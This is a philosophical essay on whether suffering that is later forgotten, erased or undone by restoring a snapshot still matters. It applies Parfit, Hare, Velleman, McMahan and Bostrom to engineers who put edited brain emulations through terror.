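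Philosophers call this preference a *bias toward the future*. People with the bias would rather have their pains behind them and their pleasures ahead of them, even when this makes their lives contain more pain or less pleasure. Parfit's other examples show how little the preference has to do with forgetting:

| | Pain still to come | Pain already over |
|---|---|---|
| With induced amnesia | One hour later today: he is concerned | A month of agony that has just ended: he is indifferent |
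| Without induced amnesia | A month of agony in ten years' time: he is distressed | Three days of severe pain in 1979: he is indifferent |

Parfit's attitude depends on whether the pain is over. He is as indifferent to the three days of pain in 1979, which he remembers, as he would be to a month of pain that a drug had made him forget. He assumes that the memories are not painful, and he knows a few people who find the thought of their past pains mildly distressing. If indifference showed that a pain had not been bad, it would show this about remembered pains too. As he writes, "our equanimity does not show that our past suffering was not bad."

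Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to mind future suffering more than past suffering. Parfit imagines a man named Timeless, who doesn't have this bias. When his nurse tells him that his ten-hour operation was yesterday and not today, Timeless is just as gloomy as before, since his life contains the same ordeal either way. Most people feel that he is making a mistake, but Parfit finds it hard to say what the mistake is. Our inability to change the past isn't enough to explain it, because a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, and he would still be greatly relieved to have it behind him.

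Parfit (1995) was inclined to think that time's passage is a myth, which would support caring equally about past and future experiences. Others would say that past pain no longer matters because time really passes. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski surveys the arguments on both sides and finds it surprisingly hard to justify caring less about past experiences.

The engineers don't need to settle this dispute. Even if the most extreme view is correct and past suffering doesn't matter at all, the variant's terror would stop mattering as soon as the run ended, whether or not the engineers erased the memory. Erasure would still prevent flashbacks, but it wouldn't make the terror itself matter any less.

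### The past pain of other people

People do not always treat another person's past pain as they treat their own. Parfit imagines living in exile and seldom getting news of his dying mother. He hears that she faces months of severe pain that drugs can't relieve. The next day he learns that she has already been through those months of pain and is dead. If past pain didn't matter, he should be greatly relieved, but he thinks he would be almost as distressed as before.

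Her death is only part of the reason for Parfit's distress. He would feel much the same if she had been free of pain for a month before she died. He would be less distressed if she were still alive and comfortable, but he suspects this is because her own indifference to her past suffering would influence him. If she is dead, she has no attitude that could influence him, so he regards that case as the purest test of his concern for her.

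A variant after a successful erasure is more like the mother who is alive and comfortable. It doesn't mind what happened, and the engineers may mind less as a result. But unlike the mother, who knows what she went through, the variant is indifferent because the engineers removed its knowledge of what happened.

Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) retells a puzzle about this difference that the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2008. Your daughter is spending the summer in Japan and needs her wisdom teeth removed. Depending on which drugs are available, she will have either a painful extraction on 27 July or an unpleasant but painless one on 29 July. If a letter telling you this reaches you at home on 28 July, you will probably hope for the painless extraction tomorrow. Now suppose the letter came earlier and you flew to Japan. On 28 July you are standing at her bedside while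 she sleeps, and you don't know whether she has had the operation. Most of the people Hare asked would now hope she had the painful one yesterday.

The daughter's pain is the same in both cases, so it is odd that a flight should change which operation a loving parent hopes for. Hare (2013), in *Time*, suggests several possible triggers. The parent at the bedside is close to the daughter and vividly aware of her present condition. They will also talk soon, and she will be glad then if the worst is over. The parent at home won't speak to her for a long time, and by then both will wish that she had had the less painful operation.

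Hare concludes that we should want other people's pains to be behind them, as we do our own, though many people's intuitions are against it. He argues that it is irrational to be too selective about when we take this attitude for others. He also notes that the distant parent's preference becomes less stable as the parent learns more about the daughter's condition, for example by watching her on video. Sung, in *Time Bias and Altruism*, follows him in arguing that our concern for others should have the same time biases as our concern for ourselves. Weijers (2019), in *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?*, thinks the bias is less common than these examples suggest, because people evaluating a life generally care about what happens in it, not when it happens.

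### Experiments on the bias

Philosophers long relied on their own reactions to such cases. The first experiment they took up was by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2008), who asked people what payment would be fair for a session of boring data entry. People wanted 60 per cent more for work they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but when the worker was someone else, they recommended the same amount in both cases. This fitted Parfit's view that people have this bias about their own experiences but not about other people's.

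Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton got a different result in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021). They described pleasant and unpleasant events and asked whether people would prefer them to be in the past or the future. Participants preferred their own unpleasant experiences to be over, as expected, but a clear majority also preferred this for another person. The researchers suspect that the results differed because Caruso's participants knew nothing about the stranger they were judging, while participants with more information could imagine themselves in the other person's position and choose what they would want for themselves.

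In these studies, the past and future events were equally good or bad. Parfit's patient prefers ten times as much pain if it is in the past, so *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) tested that ratio with a story about an astronaut. Halfway through a ten-year voyage, the astronaut wakes up and briefly can't remember how the crew programmed the ship's food dispenser. On one schedule, it served a meal the astronaut really dislikes on ten occasions, most recently yesterday. On the other, it will serve that meal only once, tomorrow. Other participants read a version about a favourite meal, and in half of the versions the astronaut was someone else.

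The researchers expected people to accept ten disliked meals in their own past to avoid one in the future, but not to want the same for another person. They did not find this difference between judgements about oneself and about others, and they conclude that philosophers can't use such a difference as evidence that the bias is irrational. The study is limited because the researchers excluded 220 of the 522 people they recruited online, who either didn't answer the questions or failed an attention check, and because a disliked meal is much milder than ten hours of surgery.

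Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney (2020) used electric shocks instead of meals. People showed less bias when the past shocks would have been worse than the future ones, and also when they truly believed they could affect the past. This suggests that people disregard past pain partly because they usually can't do anything about it, although Parfit's prisoner shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

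The experiments show that judging someone else's pain does not reliably protect against the bias. Participants who knew enough about another person often judged as they would have for themselves, and engineers with detailed recordings would know a great deal about a variant. They may therefore not automatically give its past terror proper weight, although Parfit's example might suggest that outsiders would. None of these results measures how bad forgotten pain is. Greene and colleagues varied whose meals they were and whether they were nice, but not whether the astronaut would remember them.

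### Judging a variant's suffering

The patient in Parfit's story may be entitled to feel relieved, because the pain he dreaded is behind him. The engineers, however, were never going to feel the variant's terror. They can be glad on its behalf that the run is over, as Hare thinks they should be, but they can't infer from this how much it suffered. A patient may be glad to learn that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday, but that doesn't mean it caused less pain than a one-hour operation would have.

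The bias also doesn't excuse the engineers when they plan a run, because all of the suffering is still in the future. Suppose either of two designs would give them the results they need. One puts the variant through ten hours of terror and erases the memory completely. The other puts it through one hour of equally intense terror, but the engineers can't erase the memory, and the flashbacks are as bad as another three hours of it.

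| | Ten hours, erased | One hour, remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Terror during the run | 10 | 1 |
| Later distress | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |
| Still to come when the run ends | 0 | 3 |

When the engineers make their choice, the shorter run is clearly better for the variant. Once the run is over, they may wish they had chosen the longer one, because they would now have a calm variant instead of one with flashbacks. The only change is that the terror is now in the past. The engineers should therefore judge both designs by their totals, before and after the run. An hour of terror followed by a complete erasure would be better than either, with a total of 1.

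Hare's bedside example suggests that engineers are most likely to get this wrong just after an erasure, when they may be talking to a variant that is calm, friendly and unaware that anything happened. They are vividly aware of its present state and expect to keep dealing with it. A colleague who has only read the run's log may be a better judge of what the variant went through.

Repeated runs make the problem worse. If the engineers put a variant through an hour of terror a hundred times and erase the memory each time, the runs still contain a hundred hours of terror. Because the variant can't remember earlier runs, the engineers would have to keep count.

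## Theories on which memory changes the harm

The three-premise argument relies on the claim that suffering is bad only because of how it feels. Some philosophers think its badness also depends on something that memory helps to provide, such as a place in the story of a life or a self for the pain to belong to. If they are right, erasing the variant's memory might make the terror itself matter less, as well as preventing flashbacks.

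### Plato's oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without mind, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus would be unable to know that he was enjoying himself, remember having done so, or work out that he would do so again. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster, not of a man, and Protarchus has no answer.

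Socrates is arguing that a good life needs more than pleasure. He and Protarchus have agreed that *the* good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more. A life of pleasure alone fails that test. So does the next life they consider, which has complete knowledge and perfect memory but no pleasure or pain, and they agree that everyone would prefer a mixture of the two lives. The argument doesn't show that forgotten pleasure is worthless, any more than the second example shows that knowledge is worthless. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that forgotten pain matters little.

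Another reason the point doesn't apply well to pain is that a life may need several things to be good, but constant agony is enough to make it bad. If Socrates had offered Protarchus a whole life of the greatest pains, with no memory of any of them, Protarchus would hardly have been indifferent.

The example also removes more than memory, so it can't show what memory alone contributes. Protarchus lacks true opinion too, so he can't think that he is enjoying himself while he is. The terrified variant knew that it was terrified, and an erasure would remove only its later memory of a few hours.

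### A bad chapter in a life

A better case for the importance of memory rests on the value of a whole life rather than of a single episode. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its moments, which conflicts with how Kahneman and colleagues calculate total utility. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and slides into misery in old age. He expects most people to think the improving life is better, even if every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other.

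Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events bear on one another, and not simply on later years counting for more. A politician who wins office after years of struggle has earned a reward. If he instead wins the lottery and retires, he may be just as well off from day to day, but his struggles turn out to have been unnecessary. Similarly, someone who learns from a misfortune can redeem it. If a life's value were only the sum of how well off the person was from day to day, someone urged to learn from a tragedy could reasonably reply that they would rather read a book, because an equally valuable lesson would add just as much.

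On this view, a misfortune affects the value of a life according to its importance in the story of that life rather than how much it hurt. If the variant's terror left it unable to trust anyone for years, the terror would be a turning point. If the engineers completely erased the memory of the terror, the episode might lead to nothing and hardly figure in the variant's story. Erasure could then reduce the harm to the variant's life as a whole by more than the harm the flashbacks would have caused.

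But the terror would still be part of the variant's life. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) explains that a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one by limiting what people can truthfully say in evaluating it and which feelings about it are appropriate. Erasure removes many of the terror's consequences and changes what the variant can say about the run, but the truth about the run doesn't depend on what the variant knows. A biographer who had read the engineers' log would have to include the terror and report that the people who caused it had then removed the variant's knowledge of it. That removal could make this chapter of the variant's life worse.

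Erasing the memory also takes away a chance to give the suffering some meaning. The variant can't learn from an ordeal it knows nothing about, forgive the engineers for it, or persuade them to change their methods. Velleman compares two people who are equally well off at every moment. One has ten troubled years that lead to a happy marriage with the same spouse, and the other has ten equally bad years that end in divorce and a happy second marriage. He thinks the bad years spoil the first person's life less. The variant's suffering might likewise spoil its life more if the engineers erase the memory, because the variant can then no longer redeem it.

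How much that chance is worth depends on the case. There may be nothing to learn from hours of terror caused by a faulty edit, and some people never come to terms with a trauma. Remembering it may add wasted years to their lives. So the theory gives the engineers a reason to erase the memory and a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't settle in general whether they should erase it.

Erasure also does not make the terror milder. Velleman holds that later events can change what an experience contributes to a life, but not how well off the person was at the time. Nobody would say that a man's deprived childhood wasn't so bad because his youthful hopes came true at fifty. Velleman also thinks that people have two sets of interests, one in how they fare at each moment and one in how their lives go as a whole, and that the second does not automatically override the first. Even if erasure improved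 the variant's life story, the variant's interest in not being terrified during the run would be just as frustrated.

Other philosophers reject the idea that a life story has this kind of value. Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that narrative factors matter only when they affect a person's experience. On his view, making sense of the terror would help the variant only if the variant felt better for it, and the engineers could weigh that comfort against the flashbacks. Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend *well-being atomism*, the view that a life's value to the person living it depends only on the value of each of its moments. If they are right, a life has no separate value as a whole that an erasure could raise or lower.

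Velleman's theory also has an awkward consequence for a badly damaged variant. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care about one sequence of moments more than another. He concludes that the cow's good and bad moments don't add up to anything. An ordinary human emulation can think about its life as a whole, but a bad edit might destroy that ability. Each moment of terror would then still be bad for the variant, but ten hours of it would be no worse for it than one. This is hard to accept, because a farmer who can end a cow's pain either now or in a week seems to have a good reason, for the cow's sake, to end it now.

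### Harm as a lasting loss

Salis and Brenna define harm as a lasting fall in wellbeing below an acceptable level, which gives memory a role. In their account, phenomenal pain, the immediate sensation, can lead to harm through the body, as when it raises a patient's blood pressure enough to cause a stroke. It can also lead to harm through memory, which gives rise to the lasting effects they call abstract pain. They imagine doctors who let the pain continue but treat every bodily reaction to it, using beta-blockers for blood pressure, insulin for blood sugar, and treatments even for stress responses that nobody has discovered yet. They suggest that this pain might cause no harm directly but could still cause harm once the patient's memory had encoded it.

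Doctors can't prevent all the lasting effects of a patient's pain, but engineers might come close to doing so for an emulation. They could hold its simulated blood pressure and stress hormones steady during a minute of agony, then delete the memory. If harm has to be a loss that continues after the pain, the agony would not have harmed the emulation.

A case without erasure shows the problem with this result. Two people die at the same moment, one peacefully and the other after a minute in a fire. Death is an equal loss to both, and the person in the fire dies too soon for the pain to have lasting effects. On this reading of the definition, that person suffered no more harm than the other. A definition of harm that leaves out the difference between those two deaths can't be a complete account of what is bad for people.

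Salis and Brenna's definition of harm can also be read more generously. They don't specify how long a fall in wellbeing has to last, and hours of terror are a fall that lasts for hours. They also list a stimulus's intensity and timescale among the features likely to link a painful experience to harm. On this reading, the variant's terror would count as harm even after a perfect erasure, and only brief agony would fall outside the definition.

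Salis and Brenna still hold that doctors who can anticipate severe pain have an ethical duty to reduce it by whatever means they have, even if patients will forget it. The definition may therefore be useful for deciding which medical procedures to call harmful, but the engineers couldn't use it to measure how bad a forgotten hour was. They could agree not to call the variant's agony a harm and still have strong reason to prevent it.

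### What the sufferer wants

On preference-based views, something is bad for people to the extent that it frustrates their desires. How bad a forgotten pain is then depends on what the person wants and when they want it. A variant might have quite different desires at different stages:

| Stage | What the variant might want | How bad the terror seems |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Useful results and no memory of any suffering | Not very bad |
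| During the run | For the terror to stop at once | Extremely bad |
| After erasure, uninformed | Nothing in particular about the run | Not bad at all |
| After erasure, informed | Perhaps that the run had never happened | Possibly very bad |

The best case for discounting forgotten pain rests on what people want beforehand. Many people Kahneman asked about the forgotten operation seemed not to care about the pain. If their calm and considered wishes determine what is good for them, a drug that removes the memory gives them most of what they want.

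However, the patient who screams for the surgeon to stop also has a desire, probably one of the strongest of their life. A preference-based view can't easily leave this desire out, because wanting a pain to stop is a large part of what makes it suffering. Hersch and Weltman mention a version of the view called *concurrentism*, under which a desire counts only if the person has it at the same time as the thing desired. The variant's desire for the terror to stop was frustrated throughout the run. By the time the engineers erase the memory, the variant no longer has that desire, so erasure can't satisfy it.

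Other versions allow later events to satisfy earlier desires. Velleman describes philosophers who think that death can make people worse off before they die, because it prevents the fulfilment of desires they have then. By similar reasoning, if the variant spent the run hoping to forget it, a later erasure would make the variant better off during the run. If it hoped to tell somebody later what had happened, erasure would make it worse off during the run. Velleman finds such backward effects on wellbeing highly counterintuitive. Even if such effects are real, the variant also had a desire for the terror to stop, which went unfulfilled.

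After the erasure, the variant has no complaint only because it doesn't know what happened. Many defenders of preference-based views count only the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. On these views, the engineers would need to ask what the variant would want if it knew about the run. It might not mind, but they couldn't assume so.

That leaves a conflict between what the variant wanted before the run and what it wanted during it. A calm person can consider their whole life, and people sometimes ask others to hold them to a decision, as when a dental patient tells the dentist to keep going whatever the patient says later. But only the person in pain knows how bad the pain is. Sandberg's volunteer had at least agreed in advance to a painful experiment. If the terrified variant never agreed to anything like its ordeal, the engineers have no earlier wish to weigh against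 its desire for the terror to stop.

### Pain with nobody to own it

Harrison (1989), in *Theodicy and Animal Pain*, gives memory a more fundamental role than any of these theories. To explain how a good God could allow animals to suffer, he argues that they don't suffer as people do. He claims that pain has to belong to somebody, which is possible only if consciousness continues from one experience to the next.

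One of Harrison's examples is an "amnesiaesthetic", a drug that causes paralysis and amnesia, like the one Dennett imagined. He developed the idea from Wittgenstein's question about what difference it would make if anaesthetics only made people forget pain. Harrison thinks a patient given the drug might accept that pain had occurred during the operation but would not be inclined to say "I experienced pain".

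In another example, a man named Jones has terrible nightmares. He moans and sweats in his sleep, remembers nothing in the morning, and is only mildly curious when his wife tells him about it. One night he wakes during a nightmare with his heart pounding. Harrison thinks Jones can now "own" the terror, because he has connected his waking self with his dreaming self.

If this is right, erasing the variant's memory might mean that its terror belonged to no one. But Jones's reaction in the morning is poor evidence of what he felt during the night, for the same reason that a patient's calm in the recovery room is poor evidence of what the patient felt during the operation. Jones may also have discovered, on waking, a terror that was already his.

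Harrison also makes a concession that undermines the surgical example. He doesn't claim that forgotten pains were never painful. He distinguishes an injection he had at four, and has since forgotten, from the ones he had as a newborn, because at four he could already connect his sensations and think of them as happening to him. An adult in surgery can do this too, provided the drug affects memory only afterwards, and so could the variant during its run. By Harrison's standard, their pain belonged to them whatever they later remembered.

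Harrison credits C. S. Lewis with a similar argument. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), Lewis distinguished sentience from consciousness. A merely sentient creature might have three sensations in a row without being aware that one had followed another. To notice the sequence, it would need something that outlasted each sensation and recognised itself as the same throughout, which Lewis called consciousness or soul. Two lashes of a whip would cause two pains, but the creature could not think that it had had two pains. Lewis concluded that much apparent animal suffering might not be suffering in any real sense, though he thought that apes, elephants and the higher domestic animals probably had some kind of self.

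Lewis's argument depends on memory during an experience, not on memory of it afterwards. To notice that a pain is continuing, a creature must retain something of the moments just before. The variant could do that throughout its run, so a later erasure would not turn it into one of Lewis's merely sentient animals. To do that, the engineers would have to clear its memory continually during the terror, probably every second or so. Even then, by Lewis's account, there would still be separate pains. He thought they did not amount to suffering without a self to recognise them. But a pain may well be bad for a creature that can't think "I am in pain".

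### Memory within an episode

Clearing memory during a run could reduce felt suffering even if Lewis was wrong about animals. In a passage that Salis and Brenna quote, he used "pain" in two senses. The first is a particular kind of bodily sensation, which a person may or may not dislike. The second is any experience that a person dislikes, and is synonymous with suffering or anguish. Pain in the second sense often depends on memory. Someone who can't remember the past hour may still feel a burn, but can't despair at having hurt for an hour without relief.

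Later in *Philebus*, Socrates says that purely mental pleasures are "entirely derived from memory". Glannon noted that dread also depends on memory. Clearing an emulation's memory while it runs could therefore reduce its dread. This would not contradict the three-premise argument, because the clearing would change what the emulation feels at the time.

The case of Henry Molaison (H.M.) might seem to show that such clearing would work. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, thought his amnesia helped explain why he lived with so little stress. In her book, quoted in BrainFacts' *Patient Zero*, she attributes much of the anxiety and pain of daily life to dwelling on long-term memories and worrying about the future. Molaison also rarely mentioned being in pain, hungry or thirsty.

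Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, tested whether memory loss explained Molaison's difficulty in reporting pain, hunger and thirst. Eating made no difference to how hungry or thirsty he said he was. The researchers also tested his perception of painful heat and compared his performance with that of five other people with severe amnesia. His ability to identify painful heat was impaired, which they attributed to the loss of his amygdala on both sides of the brain rather than to his amnesia, though the same operation had caused both.

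Molaison's muted response to pain is therefore weak evidence that forgetting makes pain easier to bear. His low stress is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the amygdala is central to fear. He could also still keep information in mind for short periods, so he might have noticed that a pain had lasted several seconds. By contrast, not knowing why they were sad may have prolonged the sadness of Feinstein's amnesic patients.

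A variant whose memory the engineers kept clearing might have the same problem. Clearing would spare it the dread that builds from minute to minute, but it would feel a fresh shock each time.

Whether the variant gains overall depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the terror causes 5 points of distress in every minute of a five-minute run. Each earlier minute that the variant remembers adds 1 point of dread, and any minute that begins with no memory of what is happening adds some shock. The first minute always includes the shock. These numbers are invented, but they show how the trade-off works:

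| | Shock adds 1 point | Shock adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left alone | 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 (total 36) | 8, 6, 7, 8, 9 (total 38) |
| Memory cleared once, after the run | 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 (total 36) | 8, 6, 7, 8, 9 (total 38) |
| Memory cleared after every minute | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 (total 30) | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 (total 40) |

Over the five minutes, clearing memory every minute removes 10 points of dread and adds four shocks, so it reduces felt suffering only if each shock adds less than 2.5 points of suffering. A longer run would strengthen the case for clearing if the dread kept building, and weaken it if the variant would have got used to its situation or taken comfort from having survived so far. Clearing the memory once at the end does not change the total in either column.

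The engineers could test these effects with a very mild discomfort before relying on them. They would also need to set up the clearing in advance, and if they expected terror, they could instead cancel the run or stop it as soon as the terror began. To protect a variant from unforeseen terror, they would have to keep clearing its memory during every run, including the harmless ones. That would make the variant of little use for testing an edit meant to help it learn faster.

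## Restoring an earlier copy and the question of who is spared

When engineers delete a memory, the mind that suffered carries on without it. A rollback instead starts an earlier copy that never had the memory. Suppose the engineers save a snapshot of an emulation at nine in the morning, then edit a copy and run it. By ten the edited copy is terrified. They stop it at noon and start the snapshot at one. The restored emulation thinks it is nine o'clock. It can learn from a clock that four hours have passed, but it has lost no memories of them, because it was not running.

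Two descriptions fit everything the engineers could observe. The natural one is that the emulation suffered and then got relief. The other is that one mind was terrified for two hours and then stopped existing, and another mind, which had never needed relief, started in its place.

Rollback stops the current run and starts an earlier snapshot. Stopping the run ends the terror and prevents flashbacks, because the variant is no longer there to have them. The engineers could do this without starting the snapshot. Starting it adds a calm life that continues from nine o'clock, which benefits the sufferer only if that life is in some sense the sufferer's own.

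A change in timing makes it harder to believe that restoring an earlier snapshot relieves the emulation that suffered. Suppose the engineers start the snapshot on a second computer at ten, just as the terror begins on the first. Hardly anyone would say that running the calm copy relieves the terrified one. Waiting until one o'clock to start the snapshot changes nothing inside either mind, so it's unclear how the delay could make the restart relieve anyone.

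The terror was equally bad whichever description is right. Whether the restored copy is the same individual as the sufferer affects only who benefits from the restart and what the sufferer loses when its run ends.

### Psychological continuity

According to psychological theories of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them. The variant and the restored emulation are both connected in this way to the emulation that the engineers saved at nine, but neither developed from the other. The edit complicates these connections slightly, though a small edit would leave nearly all of the memories and character in place.

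If both are the same person as the nine o'clock emulation, they must also be the same person as each other. Then the restored emulation did suffer but doesn't remember it. But the same reasoning applies when the two run side by side, and it would imply that one person is terrified on one computer and calm on another. Many philosophers avoid this by adding that identity can't branch, so if two minds have an equal claim to be the original, neither is.

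Parfit thought the branching showed instead that identity isn't what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a scanner that sends a perfect copy of him to Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die within a few days. The copy tries to console him by promising to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argues that he should regard this prospect as about as good as ordinary survival, because the copy will have nearly all of his memories, plans and affections. On this view, the variant loses little when the engineers stop its run at noon, because almost everything about it except its last three hours will continue.

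Parfit also gives a real example that is closer to a rollback. He had taken sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half of that hour. During that half-hour, he writes, he was on a branch that would soon end. If he solved a practical problem then, he had to leave himself a letter, as if to somebody else. Parfit would hardly have described falling asleep as death. But a headache in that half-hour would still have hurt, and feeling comfortable the next morning would not have made it hurt less.

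Parfit's account of survival can therefore console the variant without relieving its terror, with one exception. If the variant believed during the run that the engineers would soon restore the morning's snapshot, and it cared about that emulation's future as its own, it might be less afraid. It would then suffer less, whether or not the engineers restored the snapshot.

### Continuity of the running process

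Another view is that an emulation continues for as long as each state of its program leads to the next. A pause does no harm, because the emulation resumes from exactly the state in which it stopped. Rollback breaks this sequence, because no state follows the variant's state at noon, and the restored emulation starts from a file saved three hours earlier. On this view, the variant's terror ended, but the variant never enjoyed the calm afterwards.

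Bradley and Saad treat Emma's case similarly. They allow that a person may survive having memories erased, but they count copies of Emma that the company deletes entirely as distinct people it has destroyed. If they are right, selective deletion could benefit the terrified variant by sparing it flashbacks, but restoring an earlier copy would prevent the flashbacks only by ending that variant.

The difference becomes hard to defend when the deletion is thorough. Suppose the engineers remove every trace of the run and the edit from the variant, one connection at a time, until it matches the snapshot exactly. If identity follows the process, the sufferer has survived and is now calm, but would be gone if they had loaded the snapshot instead, even though the resulting mind would be the same in every detail. A defender could reply that a restored painting is still the original and a perfect replica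 is not. But people value originals partly for their history, and it isn't obvious that the variant should care about its own survival for that reason.

### When there may be no answer

Parfit would say that the engineers know everything there is to know. They know which states followed which, what the restored emulation remembers, and how much it resembles the variant. On his view, asking whether the sufferer really survived is like asking whether a club that closed and reopened years later under the same rules is the same club.

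A science of consciousness might, however, reveal new facts about personal identity, as genetics did about fatherhood. Kent (2019) makes this comparison in *Replication Ethics*. Before anyone knew about DNA, if a woman had had two recent partners, people could reasonably have thought that being the child's father meant acting as its father and being accepted as such. Genetics then added the fact of biological parentage, which many people care about. Science might similarly show, for instance, that a person can continue as only one successor even when two are functionally identical. Kent also accepts that the concept of identity may be elastic enough to allow several definitions whatever scientists discover.

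| View | Did the restored emulation suffer? | What the restart does for the sufferer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with branching allowed | Yes, but it doesn't remember | Gives it back its life without the after-effects |
| Parfit's view | Identity is not what matters | Preserves nearly everything worth caring about |
| Continuity of the process | No | Nothing |
| No determinate answer | Neither yes nor no | Depends on which connections one values |

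If the engineers are going to end the run anyway, they don't have to choose a row before restarting the snapshot, because doing so is at worst useless to the sufferer. They do need to choose, or at least hedge, if they could instead let the variant continue and treat its fear, because rollback may then deprive it of a future that nobody else can live for it.

### A minute, a day or a year

The further the variant has moved on from the snapshot, the more it loses. Leibniz describes the extreme case in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), in which a man can become King of China at once if he forgets everything he has been. Leibniz thinks this would be, for practical purposes, the same as destroying the man and creating a king in his place, so the man has no reason to want it. A variant would have about as little reason to want a rollback if the only snapshot dated from the emulation's earliest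 development. The example also counts against relying on the process alone, since Leibniz's man gains nothing by continuing if he remembers nothing of his life.

Most rollbacks would lose far less. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs, that do a task and then stop. In his blog post *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, he compares the end of a spur to the end of a party that a guest won't remember because they took a drug to forget it. Few guests would spend the last hour thinking they were about to die. Hanson suggests that a spur might likewise ask whether it wants to remember what it is doing, rather than whether it is about to die.

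The comparison works better for memory than for the underlying process. The guest's brain continues from the party to the next morning and may still show the effects of drinking, and a guest who is halfway through a sentence when the drug takes effect will probably finish it. But nothing in a restored emulation comes from the spur's last hours. Hanson also expects competition to favour emulations that think of ending in this way, but the attitude could be useful to a workforce and still be wrong.

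Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) offers a way to describe the cases in between. He argues that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely they are connected, psychologically and in other ways, to the person who would enjoy it. In his view, death is a smaller loss to a newborn than to an adult, even though the newborn would have lived longer, because the newborn has hardly any connection to the person it would become.

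The restored emulation's future therefore matters less to the variant as the two grow apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this future would be worth 100 to whoever lives it, and that the variant's own future, if it continued, would be worth only 80 because of its bad memories. Suppose also that each run, however long, ends with the same few seconds of intense terror. These numbers assume that the variant is fully connected to its own future.

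| Time since the snapshot | What the variant would lose | Strength of connection | Value of the restart to the variant | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | A few thoughts | 0.99 | 99 | 80 |
| A day | Some conversations and a decision or two | 0.95 | 95 | 80 |
| A year | Friendships, skills and changed beliefs | 0.60 | 60 | 80 |

The rollback is better for the variant after a minute or a day, but worse after a year. It becomes worse when the strength of the connection falls below 0.8. Length of time is only a rough guide to that strength, because a day of terror may change a mind more than a quiet year does. Time also has to be measured as the variant experiences it. At the pace of Emma's last stage of training, a subjective year would take about six seconds, so engineers who delayed the rollback by that long could erase a year without meaning to.

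McMahan would probably reject the table's middle column. He thinks concern for one's own future also depends on the same brain continuing to function, and it is unclear what would count as the same brain for software. If only the running process counts, the restart is worth nothing to the variant, even if the variant has run for only a minute.

His theory gives the engineers no reason to discount the terror itself. It gives less weight to interests in distant times, but a terrified variant's interest in the terror stopping is about the present. That interest keeps its full weight for as long as the terror lasts, whether the snapshot is a minute or a year old.

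### Ten runs from one snapshot

Suppose the engineers keep a snapshot from after the edit and run it ten times, rolling back whenever the variant becomes terrified. Each run starts with no memory of the others, so dread doesn't build up from one to the next. If each run contains 26 points of distress, like the short run described earlier, the ten together contain 260.

Theories of identity disagree about whether one individual suffered in all ten runs or ten individuals suffered once each. The answer matters to anyone who thinks it unfair to pile suffering on one victim, but it doesn't change the total.

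The online question *For what X would you be indifferent between living X days* is a rough way to measure how much people value time they will forget. Respondents say how many days, each forgotten at its end, would be as good as ten ordinary ones. Someone who answers 20 gives a forgotten day half the value of a remembered one. The person who posed the question points out that a low answer may commit people to valuing short-lived copies of themselves highly, while a high one suggests that they hardly value moments they completely forget, such as some dreams. But people could also give a high answer because ordinary days build on each other, which lets them write a book or get to know somebody, and forgotten days don't. Pain can be bad without building on anything. Someone could consistently want 100 forgotten days of pleasure in exchange for ten ordinary days and still think that ten forgotten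 days of agony are nearly as bad as ten remembered ones.

Runs are easy to count separately when they differ, for example because the engineers change the edit, speak to the variant at another moment, or let it run for a minute longer. But a deterministic computer that starts from the same snapshot and receives the same inputs will go through the same states every time. Even if the emulation needs random numbers, the engineers could generate a list in advance and use it for every run. The variant would then have the same thoughts and the same moments of fear in the tenth run as in the first.

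### Do identical runs add up?

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view *Duplication* and the one-experience view *Unification*. This is separate from the question of personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences, or two people might share one.

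Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, and torturing a person would be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, which he thought the evidence favoured, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

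Unification would also have odd effects over time. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it returned to states that had already occurred millions of years ago in another galaxy. For the engineers, unification would mean that only the first of their ten runs contained any terror, and that the other nine produced the same distress log without anyone feeling distress.

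In a mailing-list discussion of the article, Bruno (2008) called the argument from the infinite universe wishful thinking. The complaint is fair, since a view can be morally inconvenient and still be true. Bruno added that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some experiences are relatively rare and others common. But Bostrom has a separate argument that relies on this difference in frequency. If every possible observation occurs somewhere, an instrument reading is evidence only because accurate readings are much more common than freak errors. Under Unification, each precise experience would occur once, however many observers had it, so accurate readings would no longer be much more common. Someone who accepts Unification therefore needs another explanation of how people in a very large universe learn anything from observation.

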